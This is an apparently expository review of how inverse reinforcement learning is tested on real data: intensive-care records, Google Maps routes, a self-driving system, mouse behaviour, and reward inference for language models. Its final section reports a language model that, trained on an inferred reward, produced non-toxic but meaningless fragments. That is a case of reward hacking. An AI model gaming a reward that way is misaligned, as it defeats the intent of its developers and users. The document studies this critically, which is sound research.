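Recorded behaviour from doctors, drivers and mice avoids a weakness of simulations because it is not generated by the formula that the learner assumes. But the records include no true reward function to compare with the learner's estimate, so researchers usually hold back some of the records and measure how well the learner predicts the actions in them.

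### What held-out actions can test

Predicting held-out actions tests how well a model fits the expert's behaviour in familiar states, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour there. At the original fork, for example, a walker who strongly dislikes mud can behave exactly like one who doesn't mind it but wrongly believes that the short route is often blocked. A model based on either explanation, or a clone that records only how often the walker takes each route, would get the same score on new walks there. But at the fork with seven dry tiles, a learner that plans with the wrong explanation can choose the wrong route.

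Testing on held-out data from other people or later dates doesn't solve this problem if those data also cover only the usual states. A good score also doesn't confirm the inferred reward, because the predictions depend on the assumed planner too. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the learner that predicted actions best in new layouts had inferred a reward that was useless for planning.

### Decisions in intensive care

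Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL, which learns an approximate posterior over rewards, to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The data describe each patient's condition and treatment daily. In one test, the action was whether to put the patient on a ventilator. In another, the four possible actions were ventilator, antibiotics, both or neither.

The records contain no reward, so the methods were judged by how well they matched the doctors' decisions for held-out patients. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and precision in both tasks, but the differences were small. In the ventilator task, all seven policies, including a behavioural clone, had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.904 and 0.920. AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random case in which doctors used a ventilator than to a random case in which they didn't.

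Chan and van der Schaar also tested AVRIL's inferred reward without the policy learned alongside it, by treating that reward as the true one and training a new policy on the recorded data. The new policy matched the doctors almost as well as AVRIL did, so the reward had captured much of the information in the original policy. But this doesn't show that the reward captures the doctors' aims, since the logarithm of their action probabilities would also fit as a reward.

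For an otherwise healthy patient, the inferred reward for ventilation rises as blood oxygen falls below the average for intensive care patients. This makes medical sense, but a model trained only to copy the doctors' actions would show a similar pattern, because doctors ventilate patients with low oxygen more often.

Doctors try to prevent the most dangerous states, such as very low oxygen in a patient without a ventilator, so the records contain little information about them. A learner can't be allowed to experiment on patients to find out more. A posterior should be wide in these states, but the medical tests didn't check whether it was, and the width of AVRIL's posterior depends partly on a setting the designer chooses.

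### Robots, routes and traffic

Okal and Arras (2016), in *Learning Socially Normative Robot Navigation Behaviors with Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught a robot to move among people. Despite the paper's title, Bajgar and colleagues list it among applications of non-Bayesian IRL, and say that work at real-world scale has generally learned only a single reward function. The title and the classification could both be right if the robot used a Bayesian model of the demonstrations but planned with one estimate, as Choi and Kim did. A prior would then have influenced the robot's reward, but the robot would have had no measure of uncertainty in unfamiliar situations.

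The largest applications learned a single reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) inferred travellers' route preferences. The states are about 200 million road segments and the actions are turns. The reward depends on properties such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type. The demonstrations were trips people took over two weeks using the app's navigation, with separate dates for training and testing.

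For each test trip, the planner searched for the highest-reward route from the start to the destination. The route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route, which averaged about 100 segments. With hand-tuned penalties, the planner matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide. The learned reward raised this to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, tested in a smaller set of cities, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%.

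This is good evidence that a learned reward can be reused for new routes. The reward of a road segment stays the same whatever the destination, but the best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. In a city with 1,000 segments and three possible turns from each, a table of rewards needs 3,000 numbers, while a table of the best actions for every destination needs 3 million. The planner can also combine familiar segments into a route that nobody has recorded. But Barnes and colleagues compared their method only with hand-made rewards and other forms of IRL, so the results don't show how well a clone with shared features would have done.

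Barnes and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each region and found that the models did worse outside their own regions. They interpret this as a sign of local preferences, though differences in the map data could also contribute.

The best reward model also included a separate number for every road segment, 360 million parameters in all. These numbers can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive correction for the gated segment, which does not help in other cities. Where the data provide no evidence for a correction, the segment's number stays at zero and the rest of the model determines the reward, with no indication that this reward is a guess.

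One of the methods for comparison used the Boltzmann model from Bayesian IRL, but it returned only the most probable reward. The table gives its results for cars in the smaller set of cities:

| Form of the reward | Routes matched exactly | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum of features | 45.2% | 3.9 |
| Separate number for each segment | 49.0% | 26.8 |
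| Neural network | 46.2% | 3.6 |
| Neural network plus separate numbers | 49.9% | 3.0 |

When the method used a separate number for each road segment instead of a weighted sum of features, it found the driver's route more often but gave far too little probability to many routes that drivers took. A high share of correct routes therefore doesn't show that a model's probabilities are right.

The choice of planner model made little difference. With the most flexible reward, the Boltzmann model matched 49.9% of routes, maximum-entropy IRL 50.1% and a mixture of the two 50.3%. Even a very large set of real trips may therefore provide little evidence about how people plan. Since the travellers were using the app's navigation, some were probably also following its suggestions instead of choosing their own routes. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't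 reflect what users want.

Driving in traffic is harder because the road ahead changes from second to second. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington et al., 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system from the self-driving company Motional. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 paths for the next few seconds, an optional safety filter removes dangerous ones, and the system picks the remaining path that scores highest under a learned reward. It learned a single maximum-entropy reward, rather than a posterior over rewards, from about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas. The researchers had removed scenes with lane changes.

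Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the system's driving in simulation as well as its action predictions. It drove for ten seconds from the start of a recorded scene, so its earlier choices determined its later positions. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react to it. The system's collision rate was 0.3% without the safety filter and 0.1% with it, compared with 0.5% for a standard hand-written rule for following other cars.

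The system could recover from unfamiliar positions partly because of how its designers built and trained it. During training, they randomly shifted the car's starting position, direction and speed, and taught the system to return to a path close to the human's. In a smaller test, removing these shifts raised the tailgating rate from 1.5% to 5.5%. Every path the program proposes also leads back to the planned route. The tests therefore show that a learned reward can work well in a system designed to recover, but not that the reward alone makes recovery possible.

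On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and for 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. The human operator took over mainly where the rules required it, and twice, without the filter, because the car behaved badly. The operator also handled situations outside the system's intended use, such as construction zones and giving way to emergency vehicles. The system did not represent uncertainty about its reward, which it could have used to decide when to ask for help.

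### Animals

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analyses two groups of ten mice that spent seven hours exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and endpoints. One group had limited access to water beforehand, to make the mice thirsty, and the other did not. The method assumes that a mouse switches between a few intentions, each with its own reward.

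For the thirsty group, one inferred intention led straight to the water and another back towards the entrance. For the other group, the main intentions were exploring and resting. The researchers had changed what the mice wanted in a known way, and the inferred rewards changed accordingly, which is more informative than a prediction score. The paper also calculates the probability of each intention at each moment, which gives a posterior over which reward is active but not over the reward functions themselves.

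Other methods also allow rewards to change. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) fits a mixture of reward maps whose weights vary over time, and returns one best estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets rewards depend on earlier events. This dependence matters in the labyrinth because a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so the water port was worth little just after a drink.

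A newer method, from *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), learns how much of the past matters. Its average log-likelihood on held-out behaviour of the thirsty mice was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' method. If these are averages per step, the typical probability assigned to the mouse's actual move rose from 48% to 52%. The newer method describes the mice's movements better, but this comparison doesn't test whether it can predict what they would do if, say, someone moved the water.

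Agreement between methods doesn't prove that the inferred rewards are correct. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) compares reward maps from several methods, including one by Ashwood and colleagues, on the labyrinth data. The maps it labels as ground truth come from an earlier paper, not from a direct measurement of what the mice valued.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) compared inferred rewards with dopamine levels recorded in the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain, as mice explored an arena without any set task. The study divided the mice's behaviour into ten short units, such as grooming and sniffing. The state is the current unit and the action is the choice of the next one. An earlier study had found that a simulated agent with dopamine as its reward reproduced the animals' transitions between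 units.

Across 159 sequences, the correlation between the average inferred reward and average dopamine was about 0.3. The method used only the behaviour, so the correlation is independent evidence that the inferred reward is related to something in the animal. But it accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and dopamine isn't a complete record of what a mouse wants. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their method recovers a unique true reward.

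Wu and colleagues try to infer how much the reward itself varies from one occasion to the next, whereas the distribution in Bayesian IRL represents the learner's uncertainty about the average reward. That uncertainty shrinks as the learner sees more behaviour, but the variation in the reward doesn't depend on what the learner knows. Under the Boltzmann model, demonstrations provide information only about the average. Wu and colleagues can infer more because they assume that the expert is averse to risk, so their estimate of the spread depends on that assumption. They also chose a skewed family of distributions because dopamine signals were already known to be skewed, which makes it less surprising that the inferred distribution matches the shape of those signals.

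### What a language model's state and action are

Researchers have applied Bayesian reward inference to language models in two different ways. In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024) treat good answers as demonstrations and learn from them with Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), a version of AVRIL. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) observe a trained language model and infer a posterior over the reward that its training could have instilled.

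| | AVA | The Alignment Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | The text so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token (a word or part of one) | The whole completion |
| Dynamics | The chosen token joins the text | None, since the task ends after one action |
| Reward depends on | The text up to and including the new token | The completion alone |
| Expert | The source of the preferred or model answers | A language model trained to be less toxic or more helpful |

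The dynamics in AVA are known exactly, which removes one of the usual difficulties, but they can't help a learner return from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one. In a grid, a learner that starts in a corner the expert never visited can walk to a place where the expert has been. But a text only gets longer, so an answer to a new prompt can never lead back to a text in the demonstrations. Whatever the learner knows about a new prompt has to come from features that the prompt shares with old ones.

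### Tests on preferences and new answers

AVA's network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each token. Cai and colleagues tested whether the network gave the preferred answer in a pair a higher reward than the rejected one. A version of AVA that learned from pairs was right 62% to 75% of the time on two sets of conversations, about harmlessness and helpfulness, and one set of summaries. The usual reward model, which only learns which answer in each pair is better, was right 59% to 70% of the time.

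A version that learned only from the preferred answers did surprisingly well, scoring 59% to 71%. But five of its six scores match, to two decimal places, those of a variant that also used the rejected answers, so the table may contain an error.

Cai and colleagues also compared AVA with supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for language models. On general instructions, judges preferred AVA's answer in 58% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 35%. The gap was smaller on mathematics, at 47% to 43%. These tests measured the quality of answers. When Cai and colleagues trained a language model on the inferred reward, they used only its mean and didn't test whether its standard deviation was larger on unfamiliar prompts.

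Bou and colleagues did study unfamiliar text. They trained language models to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model, o⁺, with one from the original model, o⁻. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers φ(o) that a language model uses to represent the completion, and the weights θ have a Gaussian prior. The likelihood of each pair is

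P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options, and α plays the role of β. But the trained model was never given the original model's completion as an option, although the pairing assumes it chose between the two.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's completion in 77% of pairs. The inferred reward also separated toxic from non-toxic texts with an AUC of 0.92. In a separate test on helpfulness, the figures were 73% and 0.70. These tests are closer to a simulation than to the medical or animal studies, because the researchers knew the reward used in training.

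To measure uncertainty on unfamiliar text, Bou and colleagues compared the variance of the inferred reward with a text's distance from the training data. The correlation was 0.989. The mathematics of the model makes a strong correlation likely, however. In their approximation, the variance is

Var R(o) = Σ σᵢ² φᵢ(o)²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i. The features are scaled so that their average in the training data is zero. Doubling all of them moves a text further from that average and quadruples the variance, whether or not the reward is wrong there.

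In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. The variance of the reward distinguished the resulting completions from normal ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.56 for the toxicity classifier's score and 0.63 to 0.71 for the mean reward. The posterior contains a useful warning signal, but the variance follows the distance from the training data so closely that the distance alone might have worked about as well. Neither test measures whether the inferred reward was less accurate on the unusual texts, although the classifier could have supplied the true reward for each one.

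Bou and colleagues also split their data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's size by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. They take this as evidence that the reward became more identifiable. Under exact Bayesian inference, though, five rounds give the same posterior as one pass through all the data, so the reduction must come from additional data or from the approximation. A narrower posterior can also still be centred on the wrong reward.

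The most revealing test was to train the original language model on the mean of the inferred reward and then give it new prompts that often lead to toxic text. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce non-toxic but meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the classifier itself.

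This failure did not show up in predictions on pairs. A reward from a single round predicted 76.0% of pairs correctly, and a reward from five rounds 75.2%. The single-round reward was somewhat worse at classifying individual texts (AUC 0.80 against 0.83), but that small difference would hardly have suggested that one reward would lead to nonsense. Training searched for completions with a high reward and found some that were unlike any in the data. A cautious policy that subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation might have avoided them, but Bou and colleagues used the variance only to diagnose problems.
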